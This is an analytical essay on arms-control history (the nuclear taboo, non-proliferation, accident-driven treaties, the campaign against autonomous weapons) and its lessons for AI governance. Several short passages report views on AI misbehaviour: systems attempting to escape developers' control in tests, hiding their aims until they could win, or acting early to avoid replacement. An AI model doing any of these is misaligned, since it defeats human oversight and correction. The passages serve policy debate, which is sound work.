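Fear of nuclear retaliation, the simplest rival explanation, accounts well for restraint between Washington and Moscow once each could destroy the other, but that stalemate dates only from the 1960s. The United States in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, fought enemies without nuclear weapons and still did not use their own, although attackers had used gas against opponents who could not retaliate in kind.

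Fear could still have played a part, since North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed patron. The United States also had few bombs in the early years, only 13 at the end of 1947. The political scientist Scott Sagan therefore calls non-use a "tradition" rather than a taboo, resting on prudence and worry about setting a precedent. Tannenwald replies that leaders spoke of a taboo and felt bound by one. Their words are evidence, but a leader who has prudent reasons for restraint may prefer to give moral ones.

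Sagan, Daryl Press and Benjamin Valentino tested public views on using nuclear weapons in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Americans read an invented news story in which the terrorist group al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon, and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike. Among those told that both strikes had a 90 per cent chance of working, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear one. Among those told that the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance, about half did. Many of those who opposed a nuclear strike feared setting a precedent that other states might follow.

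In 2017 Sagan and Valentino presented Americans with a version of the 1945 choice between invasion and nuclear attack, set in an imaginary war with Iran. A ground invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers, while a nuclear attack on a city would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and might end the war. Close to 60 per cent said they would approve of the nuclear attack, and approval was about as high when the civilian toll was two million. Later surveys with Janina Dill found a similar willingness to support nuclear attacks in Britain, France and Israel, though people generally preferred conventional weapons when these worked as well, and wanted fewer civilian deaths.

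Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added questions about ethics and the laws of war, and found that norms against attacking civilians did significantly restrain people. In other studies, support for a nuclear strike fell when respondents learned about its disadvantages. Survey respondents hear only the arguments the researcher supplies, but in a real crisis they would also hear from churches, allies and campaigners.

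The survey experiments also measure public opinion, but a few officials would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly's study of Cold War war games, in which officials and experts played out crises, found that participants worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. The experiments still weaken part of Tannenwald's argument. If public revulsion held back Eisenhower and Dulles, its apparent weakness today may leave leaders less restrained.

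Small, accurate nuclear weapons would help distinguish the explanations. People who object to the bomb because it kills civilians might accept a version that kills few of them, while people who object to anything nuclear would not. The protests of 1977–78 against the neutron bomb, which produced less blast and more radiation, suggest that opposition to anything nuclear was strong then. Opponents disliked the weapon partly because it made nuclear war seem more practical.

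On this evidence, "norm" is a safer word than "taboo". NATO planned for first use for decades, and Russia has made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine. Both are consistent with a rule that leaders still consider breaking, even though they would face severe consequences for doing so.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk examines why many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, although forecasters had assumed that any country able to build one would.

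Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the hardest step in making a bomb is obtaining the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both require specialised plants that are difficult to hide and have few suppliers, so governments could watch a small number of facilities and control exports. Power reactors can run on fuel unsuitable for bombs, so countries could have nuclear electricity without building plants that can produce bomb material.

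The superpowers also shared an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, states with nuclear weapons agreed not to share them and to negotiate towards disarmament, other members agreed not to acquire them, and all could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian plants. The treaty was weak at first because France, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, and members could legally build almost everything they needed for a weapon.

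India tested a nuclear device in 1974, calling it peaceful, and the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow. Suppliers responded by agreeing on which exports required inspections. NPT membership grew from 46 to 91 states by 1975. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led the IAEA to write stricter inspection rules, which about 140 states have accepted.

Security guarantees gave states less reason to build nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did without them, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Sanctions and force made cheating riskier. Israel, for example, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks a norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more, because inspections depend heavily on what states accept. The norm's effect is hard to separate from that of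 the guarantees, though, because many countries that found the bomb unnecessary had a nuclear-armed ally.

After 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its six. The arrangement did much less to restrain the states that already had them. The United States and the Soviet Union still had a combined 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended.

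### The nuclear analogy for AI

The heads of leading AI companies have called for an international body like the IAEA, and campaigners have drafted AI treaties modelled on nuclear ones. In 2019 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas made one of the more careful comparisons between nuclear weapons and military AI, and drew three lessons. He argued that building a norm into institutions can slow a weapon's spread, and that organised groups of experts can start the process of arms control. His third lesson was that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from a system's own complexity, so promises of meaningful human control over them are largely inadequate.

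The nuclear record supports the first lesson, though guarantees and threats also helped sustain the norm. It supports the second only in part. In 1946 the scientists were famous and organised, but their plan failed because neither government wanted it enough. Scientists had more effect on the test ban, when they could give a mass movement evidence about fallout.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Some adapt ideas from nuclear strategy. In one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rivals deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure it requires. Other works draw warnings from nuclear history. The philosopher Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the bomb project to argue that secrets would leak from any AI project too, leaving the leading project little time for safety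 work. Another study cites the Baruch Plan as evidence that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are very different, because many authors use it for concepts, for warnings or to open discussion of ambitious proposals, and none of these needs a close match. That is fair, but if every difference counts as a further lesson, nothing could count against the analogy. Its users still have to show that whatever made a nuclear measure work or fail is also present in AI. Writers draw different lessons even from the Baruch Plan. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly, while the campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, wants treaties that make it easier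 to give up sovereignty.

Critics mostly attack the comparison with non-proliferation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, and a handful of companies dominate their production. But smugglers have moved chips past export controls, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are more hopeful about using chips to limit who can build the most advanced models. But they doubt that anyone could stop a finished model from spreading, because people can copy the software.

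They also point out that no technical line separates peaceful from harmful AI, because a system that helps to design medicines could also help to design a nerve agent. This is the most damaging difference from nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, countries could be offered electricity in exchange for giving up the bomb, but nobody can offer them the benefits of a general-purpose AI system without its dangerous uses. Private companies also lead AI development. In 2023 they produced 51 notable models, while governments produced two. Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what states do with AI, much as Washington and Moscow agreed on rules for warships operating close together.

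None of this rules out the political half of the nuclear bargain, most states' choice to do without a weapon they could have built. But that choice was easier because the military value of nuclear weapons levels off. A country that is certain to be able to retaliate after an attack gains little from another thousand warheads, so it can accept a limit without falling behind. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point beyond which more capable AI would not be worth having, which would make a government much more reluctant to stop while its rival might continue.

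## Accidents and discoveries that led to treaties, and those that did not

Many people who want limits on AI expect governments to act only after a serious accident. The Cuban missile crisis gives that belief some support, because it helped make the 1963 test ban possible. So does the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, to which governments responded with two treaties within five months. Other shocks have led to no treaty, or to one that does not yet bind any country.

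| Event | What was ready beforehand | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | The IAEA's voluntary safety standards | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | A scientific theory from 1974, a UN framework for talks, substitute chemicals | The Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA guidelines on warning and assistance | Two conventions, September 1986 |
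| Fukushima, March 2011 | The 1986 conventions and a later safety treaty | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from late 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) and its health regulations | A pandemic agreement, May 2025, which countries cannot yet sign |

### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault and operator mistakes partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. A presidential commission investigated, the American regulator changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded its own inspectorate. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants. They saw no need for a treaty, because no harm had crossed a border and American regulators could correct the faults.

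The IAEA drew lessons from the accident too, and by 1985 it had written two sets of voluntary guidelines, one on helping a country after a nuclear accident and one on warning other countries when radiation might reach them.

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and fallout spread as far as Scandinavia and Germany. Moscow admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to have two conventions drafted, one on warnings and one on assistance. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 article in the agency's bulletin, experts from 62 countries produced both drafts within five weeks, by mid-August. Governments adopted them on 26 September, five months after the accident. The convention on warnings took effect a month later and the one on assistance in February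 1987.

The drafters already had texts to work from. The IAEA's published volume of documents from the talks includes the earlier guidelines as well as the working drafts. The agency employed nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to argue about who would host the talks. The guidelines that followed Three Mile Island helped to produce two treaties seven years later, although people usually cite it as the accident that produced none.

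But those two treaties required little of governments. One obliges a government to warn others when an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border, and the other obliges members to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend. Neither closed a reactor or banned a design, which helps explain why the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Iran and Israel had all signed or ratified both by August 1987. The convention on warnings now has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

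Rules on preventing accidents took much longer, since a treaty written within months of a disaster can contain only what people already know how to do. Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-sponsored nuclear safety reforms* quotes John Ahearne, a former head of the American nuclear regulator, as saying that after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl it took several years of analysis to work out what could have prevented them. Governments did not agree on a Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and it took effect in 1996. Its 90 members report on their own safety and review each other's reports every three years, according to the IAEA's *International legal instruments corroborate liability safety regimes*.

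In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The accident was rated as severe as Chernobyl, at the top of the international scale. President Nicolas Sarkozy of France, who was about to chair the G8 summit, pressed for deep reforms of the international safety rules, but governments settled for a non-binding action plan. According to the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety*, they also strengthened peer review and the practical arrangements behind the 1986 conventions. One likely reason they went no further is that the rules missing in 1986 now existed. Further reform would probably have given outsiders a say in how each country regulates its own reactors, which is a much bigger concession than promising to warn other countries of an accident.

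### The ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol is the only agreement of the five that took a valuable product off the market. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for the next decade. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production. Every country has since joined and, compared with 1990 levels, about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

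The discovery made the problem urgent, but much of the work toward a treaty was already done. The UN Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations, and its director, Mostafa Tolba, brokered compromises between governments. DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, had developed substitutes that it expected to sell at a profit, so it switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. This removed the strongest domestic objection in the United States. Secretary of State George Shultz, convinced by the science, persuaded the Reagan administration to support a strong treaty even though it otherwise opposed regulation.

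The treaty's design also made it easier to join. It began with modest cuts that members could tighten later, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members later added a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

Crootof's condition about substitutes fits this case better than it fits most of the weapons bans. Substitutes for CFCs let consumers keep their refrigerators and the largest firms retain their customers. Without the discovery of the ozone hole, the treaty might have come years later or failed, but the discovery could not have supplied those substitutes.

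### COVID-19 and the unfinished agreement

Outbreaks before COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses in how governments cooperate on disease. Governments revised the WHO's International Health Regulations, which cover the reporting of outbreaks, after SARS in 2003, but they agreed on no new binding rules after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. COVID-19 killed far more people than either, and in December 2021 the WHO's members decided to negotiate a treaty. On 20 May 2025 they adopted what the WHO calls the world's first pandemic agreement. It is legally binding in form, but the United States has stayed out and nobody has direct power to enforce it.

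The agreement also does not bind anyone yet, because delegates postponed the hardest part. This is a separate annex meant to make countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

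Developed and developing countries disagree about the exchange. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries would then hand over data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines companies made from it.

In May 2026, negotiators asked for up to another year. A ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text, though delegates announced "significant progress". Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March 2027, before a deadline in May.

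The urgency of the pandemic has faded. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the agreement's architects cautioned against further delay. Two weeks later, Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), from the advocacy group Third World Network, reported that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported that when the November talks opened, Congo was facing another Ebola epidemic and the WHO's director-general was again asking governments to complete the agreement.

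Governments also missed a chance to restrict laboratory research that makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. Biosecurity experts had worried about leaks long before 2020. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online companion to a book that calls for a halt to the most advanced AI research, argues that even a small chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory should have been enough for a ban. Few researchers do such work, and its benefits so far are slight. Yet it continued largely unrestricted around the world in 2025, though the United States was moving to stop funding it. The companion adds that the issue may now be harder to solve because it has become partisan.

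### Five proposed conditions

Analysts who compared these five events for lessons about AI concluded that a shock is more likely to produce an international agreement when five conditions are in place:

- an established institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political interests that point the same way
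- a solution that governments can adopt quickly.

Five cases are too few to test five overlapping conditions. The analysts chose events that were well documented, familiar in debates about AI, and varied in outcome. Including failures was sensible, because successes alone could not have shown what failures lack. But the cases are not independent, since the response to each reactor accident changed what governments needed after the next one. The analysts call their conclusions a rough map and say that acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia still need to be examined.

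A disaster isn't always necessary, either. Governments agreed on the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty without one. COVID-19 shows that severe harm across borders isn't enough, even when an institution already exists. The dispute over the virus's origin may help explain why nobody banned the riskiest research, but it has little to do with the argument over who gets vaccines.

Of the five conditions, aligned interests explain the outcomes best, but they are also the easiest to infer in hindsight from a treaty's success. The ozone case is better evidence than most because DuPont's substitutes, which changed its interests, came before the treaty. Chernobyl fits because the conventions required so little that almost any government could accept them. The pandemic annex would require poorer countries to give up data and richer ones to give up control of some medicines, and it has stalled.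 How much an agreement requires of its members seems to matter more than how frightening the event was.

AI falls short on several of these conditions. No international body for AI matches the IAEA in both technical knowledge and the power to convene rivals. If an AI system disrupted financial markets in several countries, investigators might have to decide whether the fault lay with the model, the company that deployed it or a person who misused it.

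### Judging an AI warning shot

In 2026 a group of researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose systems, proposed a more detailed test. They count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The event has to meet eight criteria:

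- Likely. People can plausibly expect it to happen.
- Timely. It comes early enough to leave room for prevention.
- Visceral. It makes a strong impression.
- Sudden. People experience it as a single moment.
- Unexpected. It contradicts what its audience believed, so that people reconsider.
- Attributed to AI. People believe AI caused it, whether or not that is true.
- Backlash. People turn against further AI development instead of investing more in it.
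- Response available. Well-placed advocates have a workable and legitimate policy ready.

The researchers leave the last criterion out of their verdicts because it depends on preparation more than on the event.

An AI-assisted pandemic would be sudden and horrifying, but probably hard to blame on AI. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza began, and an engineered virus might carry no sign that a model helped to design it. An AI company's records could reveal the link, but the company might have deleted them or want to hide them. A careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors. Even if the link were clear, governments would want AI to help develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, so they might speed up AI development. They would also be busy responding to the pandemic while AI research continued.

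Military uses of AI are less likely to provoke a backlash. In 2017, the American military began developing the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to help choose targets. About 80,000 personnel now use it. Language models have reportedly made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from earlier image-recognition software. Much of this technology is secret, it was introduced in stages, and generals who see it work will want more.

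Armed robots would make a stronger impression, especially if police in a rich democracy used them against a crowd. But Ukraine's forces captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines, and the public outside Ukraine hardly noticed. Ukrainian commanders credit robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent, which gives other armies a reason to buy them. If a robot did cause outrage, people might blame its manufacturer or the police rather than the AI research behind it. A third military possibility is AI-written software that lets one drone defeat ten. Officials would take that seriously, but leading governments would probably invest more, and only those that had fallen behind might want limits.

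Attacks on infrastructure are easier to trace to AI, because an AI agent works at a speed that investigators can recognise and AI companies sometimes detect misuse themselves. An attack has to disrupt daily life to make an impression. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 a ransomware attack on billing systems led the Colonial Pipeline company to stop delivering fuel in the south-eastern United States. Drivers queued for fuel and panic-bought it, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. A similar attack using AI would surprise few people after years of warnings. Its victims might blame the foreign state behind it rather than AI, and governments might buy AI for defence. The researchers accept that repeated disruption could eventually turn people against the technology.

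They conclude that there may well be no warning shot that would produce an adequate response. Some caution is warranted because that conclusion supports their case for acting now, but the individual arguments are mostly sound. The test is very strict, though. Chernobyl would fail it if the aim were to end nuclear power, yet governments agreed on two useful conventions after the accident. An AI accident could likewise lead to a duty to report accidents without creating any wish to halt research.

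### Habituation

If dangerous behaviour becomes more common gradually, people may never see a reason to react to the latest example. If Anyone Builds It calls this the "Lemoine effect", after a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. AI systems' first attempts to escape their developers' control are rare, clumsy and made in artificial tests, so people dismiss them. When a somewhat better attempt follows, people treat it as old news. The book argues that by the time an attempt succeeds, it is too late to respond.

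Near misses can even reassure people. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says that some people hear about times when commanders almost launched nuclear weapons during the Cold War and conclude that the danger was exaggerated, since no war followed. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups increasingly get their news from separate sources, which makes it harder for any event to alarm everyone at once.

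People may also draw the wrong lesson. An AI system weak enough for people to stop would be very different from a superintelligence. If a terrorist used such a system to make a weapon, companies could argue that responsible developers need to build better defensive AI quickly. If Anyone Builds It compares this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The example supports preparing a policy in advance, but it also shows that a prepared policy may not fit the problem.

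### Preparing for an accident or waiting for one

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the uncertainty is a reason to prepare. Early writers on AI risk, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, expected little warning, because a capable system would hide its aims until it could win. The essay argues that this is now less certain. Companies replace models often, so a system that expects to be replaced might act before it is ready. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might overestimate its abilities and fail in public.

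After such a failure, governments would need less foresight, since they could respond to something that had happened. They might still respond badly, but people who had agreed on a response beforehand would be less likely to panic. The essay also acknowledges that researchers who believe the risk is high may exaggerate ambiguous evidence.

The record of treaties suggests that routine legal and diplomatic preparation helps. The IAEA already had guidelines and lawyers, and the UN Environment Programme already had a framework for talks. Campaigners for a pause in AI development put more weight on public education, because people who have never heard of a danger may not recognise it when it appears. One campaigner imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals first blame power cuts or faulty updates, and most people have lost interest by the time investigators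 find the cause.

Advocates can prepare for such an event without hoping for one. Hoping for one means hoping that people die, and it gives advocates an excuse to put off work they would need to do anyway. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that no disaster is needed. Unlike most past disasters, uncontrolled AI could kill politicians along with everyone else, so they should act once they understand this. Its main comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

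That comparison counts against the argument. The first governments to recognise the bomb's power set out to build it, and the talks of 1946 failed even after Hiroshima. A government that understands a danger may try to gain control of it before a rival does.

A reader commenting on the essay argues more modestly that people learn more readily from vivid experience than from predictions, but that the experience can be fictional. The Three Mile Island accident, which released very little radiation, offers some support. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier and probably added to the alarm.

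## Autonomous weapons: the campaign and its arguments

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A few such weapons have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, a drone that entered service in the late 1980s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Its operators cannot call it off once it has found a target. Since 2013 a coalition of charities, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has pressed governments to agree on a treaty against autonomous weapons before armies come to depend on them.

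### How the issue reached the agenda

Academics were warning about military robots by 2004. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who had never worked on a campaign, began calling for an international code of conduct. Two years later he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They asked the organisations behind earlier weapons bans for support, but Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both declined at first because the subject sounded too much like science fiction.

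*Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) uses interviews with campaigners to trace how the campaign began. In September 2011 the ICRC's president discussed autonomous weapons in a speech on new military technology. The next month an internal Human Rights Watch memo raised the subject, and staff passed it around for a year without much urgency. In March 2012 Article 36, a charity that two veterans of the cluster munitions campaign had just founded, became the first to call publicly for a ban. That November, Human Rights Watch published a report that also called for a ban, and seven organisations agreed in New York to form a coalition. They launched the campaign in London on 23 April 2013, with a robot handing out bumper stickers in Parliament Square.

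Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, found the sudden interest puzzling. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, which introduces her 2014 book on the subject, she asks why campaigners chose a weapon that barely existed over depleted uranium ammunition, which people blamed for illness in war zones, or remotely piloted drones, which already worried the public. She answers that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. In disarmament these are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Smaller groups tend to follow when a gatekeeper adopts a cause, and causes that the gatekeepers refuse seldom make much progress.

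Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think this account gives the gatekeepers too much credit. The ICRC president's speech was hardly a call to action, since he also said that autonomous weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties. They instead attribute the timing to competition and personal networks. Human Rights Watch acted soon after a small rival claimed the issue, and many of the people involved had worked together against mines and cluster munitions. The order of events fits this explanation but doesn't establish Human Rights Watch's motive. In both accounts, the academics made little progress until experienced campaigners joined them.

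Sharkey's committee had favoured regulation, which would have meant technical arguments over degrees of autonomy. Human Rights Watch and its partners instead called for a ban on developing, making and using fully autonomous weapons. "We don't do arms control," Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told the researchers. The groups argued for the ban on the same humanitarian grounds as in their earlier campaigns.

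By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Tens of thousands of researchers, business leaders and public figures, including people who build the technology, signed open letters supporting its aims. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, produced the popular short film *Slaughterbots* with advice from the AI scientist Stuart Russell.

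### A poor fit with earlier campaigns

Rosert and Sauer argued in 2020 that the campaign was copying methods that had worked against very different weapons. The table shows how they compared autonomous weapons with blinding lasers and landmines.

| | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a treaty has to define | A type of laser | A type of mine | A function that almost any weapon can have |
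| Characteristic injury | Blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| Evidence of harm | Soldiers blinded in earlier wars | Hospital figures, photographs of amputees | No figures or images of victims by 2020 |
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots" |
| Legal principle | No unnecessary suffering | Distinguish civilians from soldiers | Human control, which is not yet a binding rule |
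| Leading governments | Sweden, France | Canada | None by 2020 |

Defining the weapon is the hardest of these problems. To attack a target, an army has to find it, fix its position, track it, select it and strike it. Many weapons already perform some of these steps by themselves, and an autonomous weapon performs all of them. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, points out that an inspector could not tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input. He concludes that diplomats who spent years trying to list the features of an autonomous weapon had misunderstood the task. A description based on these steps also covers missile defences such as Phalanx and Patriot, which can fire without human input. Some governments wanted to call these "automatic" to keep them out of the debate.

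Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that critics consider the American definition of autonomous weapons too broad because it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Stricter definitions, which require "full autonomy" or an ability to learn beyond what people expect, exclude most weapons now in use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead apply extra scrutiny to any system that needs machine learning to work and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises a person.

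Their test covers software that recommends targets, which the usual definition misses, but leaves out the older Harpy, which chooses its own targets by simple rules. The test is a sensible way to decide which systems need more checking, but it would make a poor boundary for a ban because few armies would give up everything it covers.

The campaign's name caused a different difficulty. Wareham credits the term "killer robots" to Jody Williams, who had led the campaign against mines. Journalists liked it and routinely illustrated it with pictures of the Terminator, but it made the weapons sound like science fiction. As with blinding lasers in the 1970s, the futuristic image made the problem seem less urgent and let opponents call any negotiation premature. This objection is weaker now that Russia has widely used the Lancet drone in Ukraine. The drone reportedly uses AI to find targets.

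### Accuracy, accountability and dignity

The campaign's most prominent argument has been that autonomous weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers, as the laws of war require. Whether someone is a civilian can depend on what they are doing and why, which is hard to write into software. Campaigners had used the same argument successfully against mines and cluster munitions.

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), share the concern that autonomous weapons may mistake civilians for targets, but warn that this argument against the weapons may not hold as the technology improves. If a weapon identifies targets better than soldiers do, people who opposed it only because of its errors will have no objection left. The argument also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as they spare civilians. A government could meet this objection by using the weapons only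 at sea or in other places with few civilians.

One argument against autonomous weapons is that there may be nobody to hold accountable for a wrongful killing, because it would be unfair to punish a commander for a strike he could neither foresee nor control, and a machine cannot be punished. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American opinion, also gives the reply from critics of this argument, which is that commanders and programmers who disregard the law would still be liable, and that armies already divide responsibility along a chain of command. This reply addresses recklessness, but it is less helpful when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed the wrong people, though that can also happen with ordinary weapons.

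Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first. They argue that a machine has no conception of what it means to take a life, so it reduces its victim, soldier or civilian, to a data point, and that better sensors would not change this. Some critics object that it makes no difference to the dead what killed them. Rosert and Sauer answer that it matters to the person dying, and even more to the society responsible, which could stop thinking about killing if none of its soldiers had to bear the burden of doing it. Other critics find dignity too vague for law. Rosert and Sauer reply that "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are also vague, yet both are central to the laws of war.

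The point about society is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on what the victim knows or feels. But dignity is a weak argument to use with a military power. Artillery crews already kill people they cannot see, and governments do not generally regard that as a violation of dignity. Militaries gave up blinding lasers partly because they expected their enemies to acquire them. The closest equivalents to that concern for autonomous weapons are the warnings about arms races and machines escalating a crisis faster than people can intervene. Rosert and Sauer mention these dangers but do not base their case on them.

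### What armies would give up

Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to need fewer people and to put fewer soldiers at risk. The weapons could keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to their operators. Most importantly, they would remove the delay between a human command and the weapon's response, which matters because an army that waits for human approval might lose to one that does not.

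Some supporters of autonomous weapons also defend them on humanitarian grounds, arguing that a robot does not need to protect itself by firing at someone it has not identified, and does not act out of fear or anger. Opponents reply that governments may go to war more readily if they expect to lose fewer soldiers.

Russia has argued that no new law is needed. In a 2019 paper that Sauer quotes, it said that states could address any concerns by faithfully applying existing law. The laws of war cover every weapon, and even some opponents of autonomous weapons accept that armies could use them lawfully in limited circumstances. But meaningful human control is not yet a binding requirement, so governments that want it will have to write it into law.

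Armies that gave up blinding lasers still had dazzlers, but a remotely controlled drone can replace an autonomous one only while its radio link works and a person has time to decide. Armies want autonomous weapons mainly for their speed and independence from an operator, and a rule requiring human control would remove both.

### Human control in place of a ban

Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners change their strategy in three ways: argue from dignity, ask for a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, and challenge the CCW's consensus rule instead of taking the issue to another forum.

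Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". It requires the operator to understand what the system is doing, be able to step in when something goes wrong, and answer for the result, so just pressing a button is not enough. Governments that adopted this rule would not have to agree on a list of forbidden machines, and the rule would still apply as the technology changed.

The disadvantage is a loss of clarity. Two enemies can both recognise "no gas", but neither can see how carefully the other's operators consider a strike before approving it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) also cites research showing that people who supervise automated systems can lose track of the situation. An army could therefore keep a person nominally in charge while the machine made the decisions.

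The campaign was already adopting this change by 2019, when its treaty outline included a duty to keep human control. It took up the dignity argument less fully. Human Rights Watch had used that argument in reports, but the campaign's main message in 2019 was still about civilians.

Rosert and Sauer thought it too early for campaigners to leave the CCW, because only 30 of its members supported a ban and no government had taken the lead as Canada had on landmines. They also pointed out that members decide by consensus only by custom and that the convention allows voting. After years without progress, campaigners began looking for another venue anyway. A vote inside the CCW might not have achieved much more, since a treaty binds only the states that join it and the outvoted governments could have stayed out.

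### How firm public opposition is

Campaigners cite opinion polls partly because of the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war which forbids methods of warfare that offend the "dictates of public conscience". They argue that if most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, the weapons may already breach the clause.

Carpenter's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) found that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed the weapons. Opposition was strongest among active-duty troops, the people the weapons are supposed to protect. Later polls in many countries, which Ipsos conducted for Human Rights Watch, found about 61 per cent opposed.

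The political scientist Michael Horowitz then tested how easily people change their minds about autonomous weapons. For *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he asked Americans a version of Carpenter's question and varied the accompanying information. Some respondents read that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons, and others read that they were not. Some scenarios involved protecting American troops. Respondents given no such context tended to oppose the weapons, as in Carpenter's survey, but support rose significantly when the scenario made the weapons seem more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

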